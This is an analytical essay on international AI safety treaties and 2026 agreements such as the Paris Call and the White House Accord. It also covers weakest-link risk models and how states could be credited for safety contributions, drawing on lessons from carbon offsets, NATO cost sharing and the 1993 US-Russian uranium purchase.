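Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to the development of superintelligence must extend to all countries, but their draft treaty could take effect before all of them join. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could change the rules faster, and that these two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

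The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing AI chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners use them. Members could still use today's AI systems.

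States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that the United States would lose its technological lead under it. They think these sacrifices are justified to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction.

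This design suits both a weakest-link danger and a race, because the two leading rivals stop together and then either admit or obstruct everyone else who might build. It fits poorly if the danger is small or if one state's accidents can't harm the others, because states would then give up useful technology for little extra safety.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less drastic treaty, which would allow AI development above a set amount of computing power to continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, their protection against theft and how the developers govern themselves. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The duties apply to large training runs, so a state with none would have little to do until one of its companies planned one.

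China might not yet trust such a network. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would have to believe that a network mostly of America's allies would pause an American model as readily as a Chinese one. That would require a lot of trust, because tests leave room for judgment. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests can't certify that a system is safe.

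Some other proposals in their review would allow only a joint international laboratory to train the largest models. The laboratory's members would no longer race one another, but if China or the United States stayed out, that country would have the laboratory as a new rival.

### The agreements of 2026

The two main agreements of autumn 2026 are much weaker than these proposals. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open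 to new endorsements, which may explain the extra states.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed the call, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta didn't sign either.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training, but to support independent testing only "where appropriate". The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version doesn't.

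The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no state parties besides the United States. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, including the signatures, that sets out four layers of control:

- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems;
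- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the option of making its measures law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

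The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

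The table shows which leading developers have signed each agreement.

| Developers | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | No | Yes |
| Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No |

If AI risks were separate accidents that added up, these agreements would be a sensible beginning. Better controls at OpenAI would reduce the danger from OpenAI regardless of what Chinese developers did. But the agreements would do much less to reduce the danger from a race, because no Chinese developer has signed and neither agreement limits how fast developers can advance. Audits might still make a race less dangerous. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they also followed a common pace, it would fall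 to about 4%.

Defenders of the agreements can reply that weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. In 1985, states signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and two years later many of them agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts. But the United States, the largest user of those chemicals, signed the ozone convention from the start. The Paris Call would be a closer parallel if the American and Chinese governments had joined it.

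### Stopping states that stay out

A weakest-link treaty can succeed without a state's signature if its members can prevent that state from building a dangerous system. Prevention is more feasible for AI than for most software because AI depends on specialised chips. Scher and colleagues point out that these chips are expensive, that few companies can make them, and that developers need thousands of them to train leading models.

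This brings in states that a count of dangerous programmes would miss. The Netherlands has no AI developer close to the leaders, but a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. If one of these suppliers refused to take part, states outside the treaty could keep buying from it. Taiwan would be especially hard to include, because China claims it as its own territory and would object to its joining as a state.

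Export controls work best against states that can't make their own chips. China can make some, so denying it imports would slow its programme but might not stop it. The coalition also couldn't safely bomb the data centres of a state with nuclear weapons. A state that can build dangerous AI and resist outside pressure therefore has to join voluntarily, and negotiators will have to offer it terms it can accept.

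Force might be possible against weaker states, but it could make matters worse. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and some historians think this pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI project could be easier to hide than a reactor if it needed fewer chips than inspectors expected. The threat of attack could also lead a state to hurry, as the threat of losing a race can.

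### A small club or a large one

Two governments can negotiate a treaty faster than 44 can, and speed matters if dangerous systems may be only a few years away. But two governments would then be making decisions about a danger to everyone, and the groups that called for a larger role for developing countries in AI governance would have good reason to object.

An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep training larger models while prohibiting other states from doing so would meet the same objection India has made to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India has always called this discriminatory and has never joined.

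Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, since their limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. Those countries would still keep the best existing systems and control the council, at least at first. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course carries more of that risk.

An AI treaty can give a say to states whose participation it doesn't need in order to work. Negotiators could require only a few ratifications for the treaty to take effect, but give every member access to inspection results and a vote on how long the halt lasts. Giving every member a veto over whether the treaty takes effect would repeat the mistake of the test ban treaty.

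### If only careful states join

A treaty that attracted only careful states might increase the risk by letting a reckless one overtake them. The table is based on the assumptions that the first system to succeed determines the outcome and that a reckless state outside the treaty has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds first.

| Treaty | Chance that the careful state is first | Its risk if first | Total risk |
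|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 19.0% |
| Long delay for the careful state | 40% | 5% | 26.0% |
| Short delay for the careful state | 65% | 6% | 17.9% |
| Long delay for both states | 70% | 5% | 15.5% |

A long delay halves the careful state's own risk but raises the total from 19% to 26%. Even if the delay made the careful state perfectly safe, the total would be 24%, because the reckless state would usually win. This is the strongest argument against starting a treaty with whichever states are willing. It applies to any plan that limits democracies first and leaves China for later, unless the democracies can slow China by other means.

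Defenders of partial agreements can point to the last two rows. A delay that uses up little of the lead can reduce the total risk, and so can a longer delay if chip controls also slow the outsider. A treaty could also delay its limits until the reckless state ratifies. Careful states would then lose nothing by signing early, although the reckless state could block the limits by refusing to ratify.

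The objection also assumes that the first system will protect the world from later ones. If the risks add up instead, every careful state that stops removes some danger, even if a reckless state goes on to win the race. The objection has little force against measures that don't slow anyone down, such as sharing warnings about incidents.

### When more states can build

A treaty will probably need to include more states over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and chips keep getting cheaper. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, and this figure falls by two thirds every year. It would reach 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If states signed a treaty today that limited training runs to 10²⁴ calculations, the limit would start with a hundredfold safety margin and have none by then. Many more countries could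 also afford the training run.

Scher and colleagues argue for acting soon because monitoring becomes harder as chips spread. They would let the coalition lower its limits over time. In Scholefield and colleagues' review, some researchers want states to revise the limits as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly by using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the rules. Those restrictions seem harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people might discover a better method without a large data centre.

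The list of necessary members would also need updating. The test ban's list of 44 states is based on which states had reactors and took part in the talks in the mid-1990s, and a list of AI powers could go out of date much sooner. Negotiators could instead set a capability threshold for necessary members, such as a number of advanced chips. Once the treaty was in force, any state that crossed the threshold would have to join or face the measures against outsiders. Before then, each state that crossed it would be another whose refusal to join could keep the treaty from taking effect.

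## Credit for states that reduce the risk

A state can reduce the danger by paying for safety research, lending inspectors or publishing tests, even if it has no dangerous AI programme of its own. A state that has one can also slow it down. A treaty could reward these contributions by lowering what the state owes, but how much each is worth depends on how contributions combine.

Published safety methods are close to a best-shot good, since one state's success can help every developer. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating resources on the main technical problems while ensuring that solutions can spread worldwide. But a method does little to reduce the risk if the most dangerous developer ignores it.

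Restraint, where a state lowers the risk it creates itself, is a different case. Suppose a reckless state creates a 10% risk and a careful one creates 5%. The careful state cuts its risk to 2%, and the treaty lets it sell the 3 percentage points it saved to the reckless state, which then raises its own risk to 13%.

| Rule | Total at first | After the careful state's cut | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
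| Sum | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Independent accidents | 14.5% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Weakest link | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Under the sum rule, the sale returns the total risk to its original level. Carbon offsets work on the same principle, which makes sense because carbon dioxide emissions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the careful state's cut doesn't reduce the risk, and selling it increases the risk.

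### Sharing the credit for research

Suppose state A is the only developer of advanced AI and creates a 10% risk. State D develops none, but its safety research would cut A's risk to 8%. The table shows how many percentage points each state adds to the risk in each of the two possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | 10 | −2 |
| D, A | 8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | −1 |

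D's marginal credit is 2 points, but its Shapley credit is 1. The other point goes to A, whose share falls from 10 to 9 even though it did none of the research. The formula splits the credit because D's research saves nobody unless there is a dangerous programme to make safer.

It seems odd to give A half the credit when A created the risk and D's research reduced it. A would even get more credit for creating a larger risk. If A created a 20% risk and D's research still removed a fifth of it, A's credit would double to 2 points.

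A has a better claim if negotiators take its programme as given. Reducing the risk then requires D to find the method and A to use it. If using it makes A's systems slower or weaker, splitting the 2 points equally is reasonable because A gives something up. If using it has no downside for A, or the treaty already requires A to adopt proven methods, D deserves both points.

States could also use credits to excuse carelessness. Suppose D had a small AI programme of its own that added 1 point of risk. One point of credit would bring its net share to zero, and D might argue that it owed nothing, not even basic precautions. But a surgeon who donates to her hospital still has to wash her hands, and a state with credit should likewise still have to take precautions. Credit should lower only what the state pays towards the treaty's costs.

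### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Suppose a new method cuts a state's chance of failing to keep a dangerous system safe from 20% to 16%, but raises its chance of building one from 50% to 65%. The risk that the state builds a dangerous system and fails to keep it safe rises from 10% to 10.4%, so the state that published the method would deserve blame for the increase instead of credit.

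Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work can clearly be separated from capability, such as testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other safety work is closely tied to capability, including technical alignment research, reliability improvements, and methods for overseeing systems too complex for people to check unaided.

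The line is hard to draw even for them. They say interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could enable riskier applications, but later list interpretability tools among the work that developers can credibly separate from capability. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work. A treaty that gave credit for safety research would increase the reward for safety-washing.

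Safer technology can also lead to bolder use, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. If A responded to D's research by deploying a more powerful system, A's risk might rise again from 8% to 9.5%. Reducing D's credit because of A's decision would be harsh, but leaving it at 2 points would count 1.5 points of safety that no longer existed. Limiting what A may deploy would preserve more of the benefit than any change to D's credit would.

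### Credit for what a state would have done anyway

The Clean Development Mechanism, which states set up under the Kyoto Protocol, is the world's largest carbon offset programme. It let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for projects in developing countries. Each project earned one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. A project that would have gone ahead anyway avoided no emissions, but the buyer of its credits could still emit more.

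Applicants had to show that their project would be profitable enough only with the income from credits, and officials often couldn't verify the figures. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. They counted a Indian wind farm among these if another farm in the same state and year was built without credits despite being smaller, less windy and farther from the grid.

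In one case from the 2021 working paper by Calel and colleagues, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm received carbon credits although another developer had built a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away without them. Handing out the credits by lottery would have wasted fewer.

The problem extends beyond wind farms in India. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects from several programmes. They estimate that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The figure was 11% for efficient cookstoves, 25% for preventing deforestation and 68%, the highest, for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a waste product of making refrigerants.

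The result was probably better because factories have little other reason to destroy the gas. But the credits also led some Chinese and Russian factories to run overtime to produce more HFC-23, because the credits for destroying it were worth more than the refrigerant. A state could similarly announce a huge data centre to earn credit for cancelling it.

Credits can also help the seller grow. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that Chinese manufacturers increased their emissions by 49% after starting an offset project. Their 2024 draft compares these manufacturers with similar firms that hadn't applied, over four years. Most of the increase, 35 percentage points, arose because faster-growing firms were more likely to take part. The projects caused the other 14 points by helping firms expand. An AI developer might likewise use money for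 safety research to build more useful products, and spend the profits on larger models.

Negotiators would face similar problems in deciding how much credit Britain should get for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026. If the government spends all of this by 2029/30, on top of the planned amount, the four-year total will be £360 million. Britain's credit would depend on how much negotiators think it would otherwise have spent.

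| Baseline | Spending under the baseline | Spending that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| No institute | £0 | £360 million |
| Britain's published plan | £240 million | £120 million |
| Spending stays at its 2025/26 level | £264 million | £96 million |

Using published plans as the baseline would encourage governments to publish low ones, while using past spending would penalise states that started early. Even the extra £120 million might earn no credit under a strict test, because Britain promised it without any such treaty and partly to protect its own infrastructure.

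The amount spent is also a poor guide to who benefits. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26. Developers anywhere can use its testing software, Inspect, for free. But the institute also describes its work as informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Findings shared only with allies may help them a great deal, but they don't help a Chinese developer make its models safer.

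### Sharing the costs of an alliance

Military alliances have a similar problem with uneven contributions. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that a large country tends to pay more than its share of an alliance's costs because it values the common defence more. Suppose that, alone, a large country would buy 10 units of defence and its small ally would buy 4. Once the large country has bought 10, the ally already has more protection than it would have bought alone, so it has no reason to buy any.

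Data from NATO broadly fitted this prediction. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national output on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

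The pattern reversed for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, where each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost. Smaller economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on these. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that sharing the cost of each additional unit works better than telling small countries to do their duty. They acknowledged that the pattern also reversed because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property.

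A fund for AI safety research could work the same way. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $60 million, $40 million and $30 million to three states. None would pay for it alone. If they split the cost in proportion to the benefits, they pay about $46 million, $31 million and $23 million, and each pays less than the project is worth to it. Negotiators would have to agree on the percentages, but they wouldn't have to guess what each state would have spent without the fund.

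Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed something similar. Their statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for independent global funds for research on safety and verification. The funds would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The proposal doesn't set a share for each state or offer lower treaty duties in return for contributions. If states could meet such a large target through their own programmes, they would be tempted to relabel ordinary AI research as safety work. Requiring cash payments into an independent fund would make this harder.

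### Buying uranium from warheads

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons. Over the next 20 years Russia diluted 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and American power plants used it as fuel. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate in *Looking Back* that Russia earned up to $17 billion, or about $850,000 per warhead. At its peak, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

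American monitors could follow the material from weapons parts to fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how the monitors measured the uranium in sealed containers. Russian workers then cut the metal into shavings, burned them to make an oxide, turned that into a gas and diluted it. Dilution lowered the share of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, from about 90% to 5% or less. Monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors, and other instruments continuously measured the gas during dilution. Russian monitors had access to American plants in return.

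The deal nearly collapsed over money. A 1996 American law made it practically impossible to pay for part of each shipment, and deliveries stopped for more than six months until the two governments found a solution in 1999. Some Russian politicians wanted to withdraw because they thought the price was far too low. Rybachenkov, who defended the deal in parliament for the Foreign Ministry, replied that, by Western estimates, Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons uranium. The purchase made many warheads' worth of material harder to reuse, but it didn't limit the size of Russia's arsenal.

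Russia might have dismantled many of these warheads anyway, since a treaty it had inherited required large cuts. The United States may therefore have paid for some reductions it would have got for free. But the purchase did not entitle anyone to build a new warhead for each one destroyed. A buyer that overestimates the benefit of such a purchase wastes money, whereas overestimating the benefit of an offset lets someone else do more harm.

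A coalition could buy AI chips in the same way and destroy them or move them to monitored civilian data centres. It would have to stop the seller from using the money to buy newer chips, perhaps by limiting how many chips the seller could own. It should also buy only chips that existed before negotiations began, so that no state could stockpile chips to sell, as the refrigerant factories did with their gas. Inspectors could count the chips, but no detector can measure how much removing them reduces the risk.

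### What to credit and what to require

On present evidence, a treaty could treat the main contributions as follows.

| Contribution | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Cash for an independent research fund | Credit towards the state's share of treaty costs |
| Trained inspectors and monitoring equipment | Credit at an agreed rate |
| Public tests and safety tools | Credit once other states use them |
| Chips that inspectors see destroyed or converted | Payment for a fixed quantity |
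| Research that also makes AI more capable | No automatic credit |
| Testing, protection against theft, warnings about incidents, and use of proven safeguards | Required of every state with a dangerous programme |

Cash and inspectors are the easiest contributions to credit because the treaty organisation can count what it receives. Some states might have provided them anyway, but that matters little if the credit only changes how states divide the bill. Rewarding states for tools after other states adopt them avoids having to predict which tools will be useful, though a poor state might need money in advance to develop a tool.

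Alignment research may turn out to be more valuable than anything else in the table, so refusing it automatic credit has a drawback. A fund could still pay for promising projects after independent experts consider how the results might increase capabilities. That would support the research without letting the state that did it take more risks elsewhere.

The treaty should mainly require restraint rather than reward it. A state that stays within the treaty's limits has done what it promised, and under the weakest-link rule, going further may not reduce the total risk. If the most dangerous state needs help to meet the limits, the others may have good reason to pay for it, even though this rewards the state that created most of the danger. They could tie each payment to a step that inspectors can check, such as shutting down a particular data centre, and stop paying if the state builds another.
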